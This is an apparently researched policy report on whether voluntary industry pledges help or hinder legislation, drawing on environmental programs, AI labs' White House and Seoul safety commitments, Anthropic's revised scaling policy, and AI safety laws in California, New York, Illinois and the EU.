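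In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a company's early action leaves society better off if the regulator's only option is a law. If the regulator can also negotiate a voluntary agreement, as the European Commission did with carmakers, early action leaves society worse off because it weakens the threat behind the negotiation. Both effects disappear if the regulator's effort changes how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass. Such results show possible outcomes, but they are too sensitive to the assumptions to be reliable predictions.

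Sometimes a voluntary program follows a failed attempt to pass a law. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, dropped it within months after strong opposition, and then offered subsidies and voluntary programs. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, treats such programs as possibly weak tools for cases where a tax is politically impossible. If so, the programs did not block the tax. But Lyon later added that they can make the next law harder to pass, because companies have more reason to fight a bill when they expect a generous voluntary program if it fails.

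### A leader that wants a weaker law

DuPont gained from a stricter treaty, but a company that goes first may instead want a looser rule. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models a market with two companies, one of which sells a better product, which can mean a cleaner or safer one. The regulator plans to set a minimum standard for both.

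The leader earns much of its profit from the quality gap between the two products, since buyers who care about quality have no comparable alternative. A minimum standard forces the other company to improve, which narrows the gap and makes the two compete harder on price. If the leader can commit itself to a level of quality before the regulator acts, the regulator has to take that level as given and chooses a weaker standard as the best option. Society ends up worse off than if the regulator had moved first. The economists warn against long delays between the decision to regulate and the actual rule, because the leader can use that time to commit itself.

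This leader differs from DuPont in how it makes money. DuPont had a replacement to sell, and a ban would create customers for it. The leader in the model profits from being the only company with a good product, and a strict rule would take that away. An AI lab could be in either position. It might welcome a strict rule if it sells testing tools or has already built the safeguards that a law would require, but if customers choose it because its competitors seem careless, it might prefer a rule that lets them stay careless. Advocates can't tell which from the lab's safety record alone, so they should look at what it says about specific bills.

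### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations treat an industry as one company. Real companies can leave the work to others, which Segerson and Miceli found makes an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000) are somewhat more hopeful. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, they find that if the whole industry will be taxed unless it meets a joint target, a subgroup of companies still has a reason to take part even though the rest benefit for free.

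For AI, the effect of a pledge probably depends heavily on whether one lab makes it or all of them do. A pledge by one lab leaves most of the danger in place if the others carry on as before, so it gives campaigners little reason to stop, and it can show legislators that a safeguard is practical. A joint pledge by every leading lab reduces more of the danger and is more likely to persuade legislators that they can wait. This suggests that advocates who want a law should worry more about a weak pledge from all the leading labs than a strong one from a single lab.

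The models also assume that companies keep their promises. In Lyon and Maxwell's version, voluntary action is an irreversible investment, like a scrubber on a chimney, but an AI lab can quickly rewrite its safety framework. Suppose campaigners in the original example think there is an even chance that companies will abandon their pledge and let the harm return from 80 to 100. The expected harm without a law is then 90, and a campaign with an even chance of passing the law has an expected gain of 35, which exceeds its cost of 30, so they should continue. If they stop and the pledge collapses, they may have to rebuild their coalition from nothing.

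Companies can spend money on lobbying as well as on safety. Models that treat the odds of a law as fixed leave out this choice, although some economists have tried to include it. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, for instance, the chance of a law depends on a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. A voluntary agreement still emerges and is better than none. But a wealthy industry may find it cheaper to lower the odds of a law through lobbying, which protects nobody, than to reduce the harm.

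The hardest assumption to apply to AI is that everyone can see how much harm remains. Regulators could measure the carbon dioxide from a new car, so they could tell how much progress carmakers had made. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a lab's safety framework has reduced the risk of a catastrophe by a fifth or by almost nothing. Campaigners and legislators therefore have to judge a pledge by how serious it looks, and an impressive document could stop a law without removing much of the danger.

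## What do studies across many voluntary programs find?

Economic models can show how a pledge might block a law, but not how often that happens. Researchers have studied many real voluntary programs, most of them environmental, but they have usually asked whether a program changed what companies did, not whether it changed the chance of a law. The two questions can have opposite answers. The nuclear industry's training program worked well but helped delay a binding rule. Responsible Care did little about pollution but later gave federal officials a security code to copy.

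### Does a voluntary program weaken support for a law?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that Malhotra and colleagues published in 2018. They tested how voters, government officials, and activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon responded to voluntary environmental programs. All three groups matter to a campaign for a law. Because the researchers decided who read about a program, they avoided the usual problem that the same scandal or public mood may have produced both a pledge and a law.

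Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. This fits the reasoning that a joint pledge by all the leading AI labs is more likely to block a law than a pledge by one of them. It also makes the strategy harder for companies to use, because they have to bring in competitors that would rather do nothing.

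But supporting or opposing a rule in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and real pledges come with lobbying and criticism that may change how people see them. A bill also needs more than public support to pass. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary action can reduce the demand for strict rules, but much weaker evidence that it has prevented many laws.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reached a more encouraging conclusion from two studies of public opinion on politically contested practices that companies have begun to adopt, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. Hearing that companies were changing their practices could raise people's support for a law on the subject, though the effect varied with their politics. This may be because the announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought needed a law.

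The two results may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary program, whereas the 2019 article is about laws that would require what companies had already agreed to do. A pledge could increase public support for a law that copies it and reduce support for one that goes further. This is only a guess from two sets of studies, but it fits the historical cases, in which the microbead ban passed easily and the much more demanding braking rule ended up in court. If it is right, advocates should be careful about what they ask companies to promise, because the public may come to think that nothing more is necessary.

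### Do the programs change what companies do?

A program's total effect depends on how many companies join and how much the average member changes. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) sets out a similar framework in a review of the early research. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) applies it to later studies, mostly of programs that governments run or negotiate.

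Most programs attract few companies. Performance Track, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once treated as its flagship program, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. If there were 200,000 facilities of equal size and every member cut its pollution in half, total pollution would fall by less than 0.15%. Governments could attract more members by making entry easier, but they tend to reserve the best rewards for programs with strict entry requirements, which few companies want to meet. Low participation is a much smaller problem for frontier AI, where a handful of signatures would cover most of the industry, so the average effect on each lab matters more.

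Estimates of the average effect tend to shrink when researchers look more closely. In 1990 the EPA started a program called 33/50, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. It ended the program in 1996 and announced that releases had fallen by half. An early study estimated that taking part had cut companies' releases by about 28% in the first three years. But the EPA had measured progress from 1988, two years before the program started. A later study found that companies had made most of the cuts before the program existed, so they may have joined to get credit for them.

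Another study found that the program's benefits in the chemical industry disappeared when the analysis excluded two ozone-depleting chemicals, which companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol. The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals, so some companies may have been preparing for those rules.

Other programs did no better:

- Climate Wise, an EPA program, changed companies' behavior for one or two years at most.
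- Members of Climate Challenge cut their emissions no more than nonmembers did.
- Some companies in the Department of Energy's greenhouse gas registry reported reductions while their total emissions rose.
- Factories certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, broke pollution rules for about one week less than other factories, in one of the more careful studies.

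Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programs are at most a modest supplement to regulation. In their review, they chose and interpreted the studies themselves and did not combine them statistically, but other reviewers came to similar conclusions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew largely on new case studies for *Voluntary approaches for environmental policy* (2003), which called the programs' environmental effectiveness "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". According to Coglianese and Nash, OECD research also found that most of the improvements probably had causes other than the programs. Morgenstern and Pizer, in *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, were a little more positive about seven programs in the United States, Europe and Japan, but they thought that deep cuts in pollution required mandatory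 rules.

All of these reviews have the same weaknesses as the studies they cover. Governments rarely measured pollution before a program began and seldom collected the same data from companies that stayed out. Companies also choose whether to join. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that bad data and self-selection have led people to overstate how well the programs work. Self-selection can also make a program look less effective than it is, as may have happened with Responsible Care. So the evidence against large benefits is stronger than the evidence against any benefit at all.

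### A scorecard for 161 schemes

The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity, tried to cover far more programs in *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). The report assesses 161 voluntary schemes, which RSPB researchers found through web searches. Most had started in the 1990s or 2000s, about 29% were British, and two thirds dealt with the environment. The RSPB was not a neutral judge, because it campaigns for environmental laws and was criticizing a British government policy of regulating only as a last resort. Three outside academics reviewed a draft.

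The researchers scored each scheme as low, medium or high on up to three criteria. A low score meant that companies met half or fewer of the scheme's targets, that the targets required little more than business as usual or were too weak for the policy goal, or that half or fewer of the relevant companies joined.

| Question | Schemes with enough information to score | Share of those that scored low |
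|---|---|---|
| Did companies meet the targets? | 91% | 64% |
| Were the targets ambitious? | 30% | 78% |
| Did enough companies join? | 52% | 57% |

A scheme needs all three to have much effect. For example, large food companies promised to limit how they advertised to children, and monitors paid by the industry found that they complied more than 90% of the time. But children saw only slightly less advertising for unhealthy food. Many smaller companies had promised nothing, and the pledges typically applied to a television program only if children under 12 made up at least 35 to 50% of its audience. A campaigner who checked only whether the companies complied would have judged the pledges a success.

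The RSPB's main result is that 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one question. That number depends a lot on the method, because a scheme with more scores has more chances to get a low one. About 26 schemes had enough information for all three scores, and only one of them avoided a low score. Given the shares in the table, that is about the result to expect if the three scores were unrelated (about 3%, or roughly one in 26). The separate percentages are therefore more informative than the 82% figure.

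The scoring also involved judgment. The RSPB counted a target as met if the result came within 10% of it. European carmakers' result on carbon dioxide was right at that limit, though they had delivered only about 70% of the cut they promised. The RSPB found the most failures on ambition, which is also the hardest of the three to score objectively. Some of the information came from the industries themselves, which probably made the schemes look better than they were.

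More importantly, the researchers usually could not tell what would have happened without a scheme. Companies in a high-scoring scheme might have improved anyway, and a low-scoring scheme might have brought a real improvement that fell short of an ambitious target. The RSPB's evidence shows that most of these schemes fell short of their own aims or set easy ones, but it doesn't show how much difference they made.

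Among environmental schemes, 53% scored low on meeting their targets, compared with 88% of the others, which covered subjects such as advertising and health and safety. Most academic research on voluntary programs is about the environment, so it may overstate how well they work in other fields, including AI.

The RSPB also doubts that voluntary agreements are cheap for governments. It cites an estimate that British officials spent 17 person-years negotiating 42 climate agreements, and a Danish agreement on packaging waste that took two and a half years. The British figure is only about five months of one person's work per agreement. The Danish example supports the RSPB's doubt better, because some laws pass in less time.

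### Threats and inspections

The RSPB found that schemes did better when the government had credibly threatened to regulate or had backed them with related rules or financial incentives. Of the schemes with this kind of support, 34% had no low scores on the questions the researchers could assess, compared with 8% of the rest. But the second group included schemes for which the researchers had no information about government pressure, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. The RSPB treated the result as only indicative.

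Coglianese and Nash also think that voluntary programs work best when regulation is a real possibility. Part of their evidence is the link Maxwell and colleagues found between membership in conservation groups and cuts in toxic releases. Neither finding separates a threat's possible effect on whether companies sign from its possible effect on whether they keep their word.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when a company's promise to self-regulate led to better compliance with the law, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

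This complicates the usual advice to threaten companies with regulation. A company that makes a promise to escape a threat may lose interest once the threat has passed, while regular inspections give it a reason to keep the promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace enforcement. Their evidence is only partly relevant to AI, because every facility they studied was already subject to a detailed law and to government inspectors, while many AI pledges cover dangers that no law deals with yet.

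### How often does a pledge become law?

These studies barely address codification. Coglianese and Nash mention that voluntary programs might take pressure off politicians, but only as a theoretical drawback, and they don't estimate how often it happens. The RSPB suggests that voluntary schemes can serve as pilots that help governments design better policy, but it did not score schemes on whether a law followed. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had generally not asked how voluntary programs affect public opinion, and names Malhotra and colleagues as a notable exception.

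Voluntary commitments are hard to study as a group, partly because nobody keeps a full register of them and a failed pledge may survive only as an old press release. Carlos Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University have partly filled this gap for AI with a database of 634 "soft law" programs from 2001 to 2019, which they describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. They define soft law as programs that create substantial expectations which government cannot directly enforce, so the database includes principles and guidelines as well as company promises. Governments wrote 36% of the programs.

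Only about 30% of the programs had any publicly mentioned way to enforce or implement their contents. The share with a serious mechanism is probably lower, since an internal committee or a set of indicators could count toward that 30%. Gutierrez and Marchant recorded the programs' contents but not what companies did afterward, so programs without a public mechanism may still have affected companies. About 90% of the programs dated from 2017 to 2019, so few had existed long enough to influence a law when the survey ended. The survey also predates the labs' safety frameworks.

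To find out how often pledges become law, researchers would have to start from a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known, so that forgotten pledges count too. Gutierrez and Marchant's database could serve for AI, and the United Nations list of 88 industry commitments from 1998 could serve for the environment. For every pledge and country, researchers would record:

- whether a law on the same subject followed, and how many years later;
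- whether the law copied the pledge's details, and whether it was stricter or weaker;
- whether the companies that made the pledge supported the law or fought it.

Researchers who recorded only whether a law followed a pledge would have counted the carmakers' braking pledge as a failure in 2020 and a success in 2024.

Researchers would also need a comparison group of similar problems on which the industry made no pledges. Both groups should have been equally likely to get a law beforehand, based on evidence such as pending bills, draft rules and petitions. Otherwise, pledges could look more helpful than they are, since companies often make them because a law is close. But as Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* points out, governments also tend to use voluntary programs where they would have trouble getting the authority to regulate, which would make pledges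 look harmful.

This would take a lot of work, but the number of cases needed is not impossible. Suppose a law follows in 20% of cases without a pledge, and a pledge doubles the chance to 40%. With about 80 cases in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The 88 commitments of 1998 might therefore be enough. If a pledge raised the chance only to 30%, researchers would need about 290 cases in each group for the same chance of detecting it.

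Matching cannot remove every hidden difference, so it would help to find pledges that companies made for reasons unrelated to local politics. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did something similar with chemical plants whose owners had joined Responsible Care because of pressure elsewhere. A food company might promise to stop using eggs from caged hens worldwide because of protests in the United States, and the promise would also cover countries where nobody had protested. Researchers could check whether those countries passed laws sooner when the company had a large share of their market. This test would still be imperfect, because a company with a large market share may also have more influence over legislators.

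## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges?

A pledge can help a law pass by showing that companies can afford a practice, but it shows little if they don't keep the pledge. AI companies have made enough safety pledges since 2023 to have a track record. The largest labs have mostly published the documents they promised. Many smaller signatories have not, and several large labs have weakened their promises to stop work on dangerous models.

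### What did the companies promise?

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* gives the full text. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, and report what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study harms such as bias and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

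The companies intended to keep these commitments until binding rules covered "substantially the same issues". But the text does not specify which government's rules count, so a company could argue that a state or European law had released it from its commitments.

The July 2023 promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a model only as powerful as GPT-4 had not promised to test it. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best one, which brought in companies behind the leaders. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024.

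Ee and O'Brien noticed that neither version specifies what a company should do with bad test results. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to red-team it.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 dealt with this gap. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. That is a strong if-then commitment, but under the same text the companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they publicly explain the changes.

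The governments already had some reason to doubt such promises. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

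### A scorecard for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers or limited access to its model weights. They looked for the answers in each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored every answer and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

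The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple did worst with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help people recognize AI-generated content | 92% |
| Report capabilities and limits | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
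| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got credit automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the best result. The red-teaming score is more worrying, since testing was the first promise on the list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the dangers the commitment named.

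Protection of model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets full marks in the detailed scores but a zero in the summary. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Reporting on models was the only one of the eight commitments that clearly required companies to publish what they had done, and a security team has good reasons not to describe its defenses. The low security score may therefore partly reflect secrecy. But at least one company had disclosed each of the security measures on the list, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves. Several signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little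 to protect.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The commitment never defined what protecting children requires, so the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it.

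The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, but doing so also advertises the models. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fit the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company would have done anyway.

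### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The fixed date seems to have helped. Wildeford reported from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati AI company G42 had just published frameworks. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories, and 12 of the 20 soon had published policies, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and first proposed this kind of policy in 2023.

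Six companies had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. xAI had published a draft. Once the deadline had passed, the companies that had missed it had little reason to hurry. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still listed eight of the 20 signatories as having no framework that November.

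The companies had also promised more than to publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original 16 had not fully kept their promises, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) allows a rough check. In December 2025, nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So fewer than a third of the signatories had a framework with the main elements they had promised, though these six include most of the leading labs.

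A framework may have all the right headings and still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural for such a young field. But they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

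### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, and its promise to pause was unusually clear. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Anthropic called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

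Anthropic's policy always had an exception. In the first version, the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and few readers seem to have paid it much attention.

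Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. GovAI, an AI policy research organization, compared it with the earlier versions in detail.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, with an exception for competitors' behavior | No promise to pause |
| Security against government hackers | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
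| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | No regular report on overall risk | A risk report every three to six months |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, partly undefined | A public roadmap of nonbinding goals |

Anthropic's risk reports cover its public models and any internal ones that it thinks pose significant extra risk. The company also has to explain in the reports why it went ahead with those models. An outside reviewer has to check a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant amount of information from the report. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

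Anthropic changed the policy partly because it feared that if it fell behind less careful companies, it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full time in January 2025, saw how the old policy worked inside the company, and led the rewrite. He has a financial interest in Anthropic, but his account includes failures as well as successes.

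Karnofsky thinks the policy clearly helped Anthropic defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic had promised strong protection against people who wanted help with chemical or biological weapons. This required engineers to build filters into the company's live systems, other staff to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky doubts they would have achieved the same protection without a public goal backed by the company's leaders, though he isn't sure it was worth the effort.

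The effect on security was more mixed. The policy pushed Anthropic to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large model. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from many small, ordinary security improvements. Employees also disagreed about whether the policy required the company to stop a skilled insider from stealing the weights.

The next set of safeguards caused the most trouble. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against government-backed hackers by then, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause, perhaps lasting years. He felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable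 judgment, but an outsider would have trouble checking that.

This is a general weakness of if-then commitments when a company does its own testing, because the more a positive result would hurt the company, the more reason it has to avoid finding one. Removing the penalty makes honest reporting easier. Outside testing would also help, without requiring the company to give up the promise.

Another difficulty is that a lab may be unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argued that a company that paused alone during such a period would look alarmist and mostly help its competitors.

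### Did Anthropic break a promise?

One critic outside Anthropic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had described its safety policy as binding the company in advance. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because they trusted the policy. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause even if nobody else did, but said the policy had always allowed revisions. He also said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. GovAI concluded that the company had made the commitment look binding and had failed to correct people who took it that way.

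Anthropic does not seem to have violated the policy's text, since it changed the rule openly before the rule required a pause. But a promise to pause is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one when it expected to face that situation fairly soon. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, where Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It could reply that those commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why, which it did at length. But if that defense is valid, the Seoul promise never restricted companies much.

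GovAI first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but viewed it more favorably after a closer look. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and it thought admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor. It also valued the risk reports, because no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But it expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Disclosing high risk in a report would probably cause less alarm than a pause. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

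GovAI's judgment seems reasonable if the alternative was an empty promise, but less so if the old promise was still affecting decisions, as Karnofsky's account suggests it was. The prospect of a pause was enough to distort Anthropic's planning, so it could also have made the company work harder on safeguards. But Karnofsky believes that most of the policy's useful pressure came from public goals and embarrassment, and that more realistic goals will work better. Anthropic's next few roadmaps should provide some evidence of whether they do.

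### Have other labs weakened their promises?

GovAI also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the new reports. By the summer of 2026, the first part of this worry looked justified. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that, according to reviewers for an index of AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. This does not show that the others were following Anthropic, since they faced the same competition and may have had their own reasons to change their policies.

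The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) draws on evidence up to June 3 of that year. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, the best grade was a B- and two companies failed. The reviewers noted that five leading labs had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but judged that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

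These grades combine many things, including harms that a company's products have already caused and its plans for extreme failures, so they don't measure whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek, moreover, never signed the White House or Seoul commitments. The reviewers' finding about pause commitments is more relevant here than any overall grade.

### Which pledges survive competition?

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted longer than Anthropic's promise to pause, but it ended in much the same way. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The company then announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In 2021 it took part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, which Wildeford reads as a sign that Google was moving back toward national security work. It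 later fired employees who protested against that contract. In early 2025 Google removed the pledge, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation.

Wildeford concedes that the change may have been justified, and a company does need some way to correct a bad promise. But Google and Anthropic both dropped promises not to do something their competitors were free to do. Each company also made its promise when the public or its own employees were paying close attention, and that attention was more likely to fade than the competition was.

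Promises to publish information have lasted better. Twelve companies published safety frameworks, and Anthropic promised more reporting in the same document in which it dropped its pause commitment. Publishing is a relatively small burden, and a competitor gains few customers by refusing. Eight Seoul signatories still missed this target, but most of them were not among the leading labs and faced less scrutiny.

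Safeguards a company has already built also seem fairly durable. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, although the filters sometimes annoy customers. So a pledge can survive even if it has drawbacks, as long as the company can meet it and keep selling its product. Security against the best government hackers met neither condition, and Anthropic stopped promising to achieve it alone.

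Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' better safeguards is designed to be kept under competitive pressure, because it applies only after a competitor has adopted them. This also means that if every lab made only this promise, none would have to improve its safeguards.

This record covers only a few years and a few companies, and the accord that labs signed at the White House in September 2026 is too new to add much. Legislators can still see from it that companies are able to publish frameworks and risk reports, which GovAI notes have already served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They have learned much less about whether a rule that halts development would work, because Anthropic dropped its version before having to apply it. Its main reason was that competitors would not stop, and a law that bound those competitors would largely remove that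 reason.

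## Which AI pledges have states and the European Union made binding?

California, New York and Illinois have written one of the AI companies' main promises into law by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's requirement starts in January 2027 and Illinois's a year later. None of the three laws specifies which safeguards a company must use or lets officials block the release of a dangerous model. The European Union's AI Act goes further on both points, but much of its detail is in a code of practice that companies can decline to sign.

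The main duties in the state laws apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest rules at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

| | Company pledges | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
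| Publish a framework | Promised at Seoul | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 | Goes to the regulator, with a public summary if needed |
| Follow it | No penalty | Fine of up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Fines for breaking the Act, up to 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Report serious incidents | No deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
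| Outside audit | Up to each company | No | No | Every year from 2028 | Outside tests of the model, with exemptions |
| Required safeguards | Each company chooses | None specified | None specified | None specified | Must reduce serious risks and secure the model |
| Power to stop a release | Company's own promise | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | Regulator can restrict or recall a model |

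All three states also want a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The bill that failed

California almost enacted a much more demanding law first. In August 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before training a model. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense.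 A new state board would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

SB 1047's ban on unsafe releases resembled the companies' promise at Seoul, three months earlier, not to deploy a model whose risks exceeded their thresholds. But the companies had set those thresholds themselves, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over a release that posed an unreasonable risk.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed at Seoul and then opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, which fell short of an endorsement. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. The opposition from the three signatories shows that a company's signature on a pledge is a poor guide to whether it will support a law that enforces something similar. It doesn't prove that they made the Seoul promise in bad faith, because they had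 other objections, including the new liability and a state regulating a national industry.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also wanted rules better grounded in evidence. He agreed with Wiener that "safety protocols must be adopted" and did not argue that the companies' pledges made a law unnecessary. So the pledges do not appear to have led to the veto, though the companies' lobbying may well have contributed to it.

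### From an expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published its report in June 2025. It recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and it compared AI labs to tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about cancer. It also favored mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and independent evaluation.

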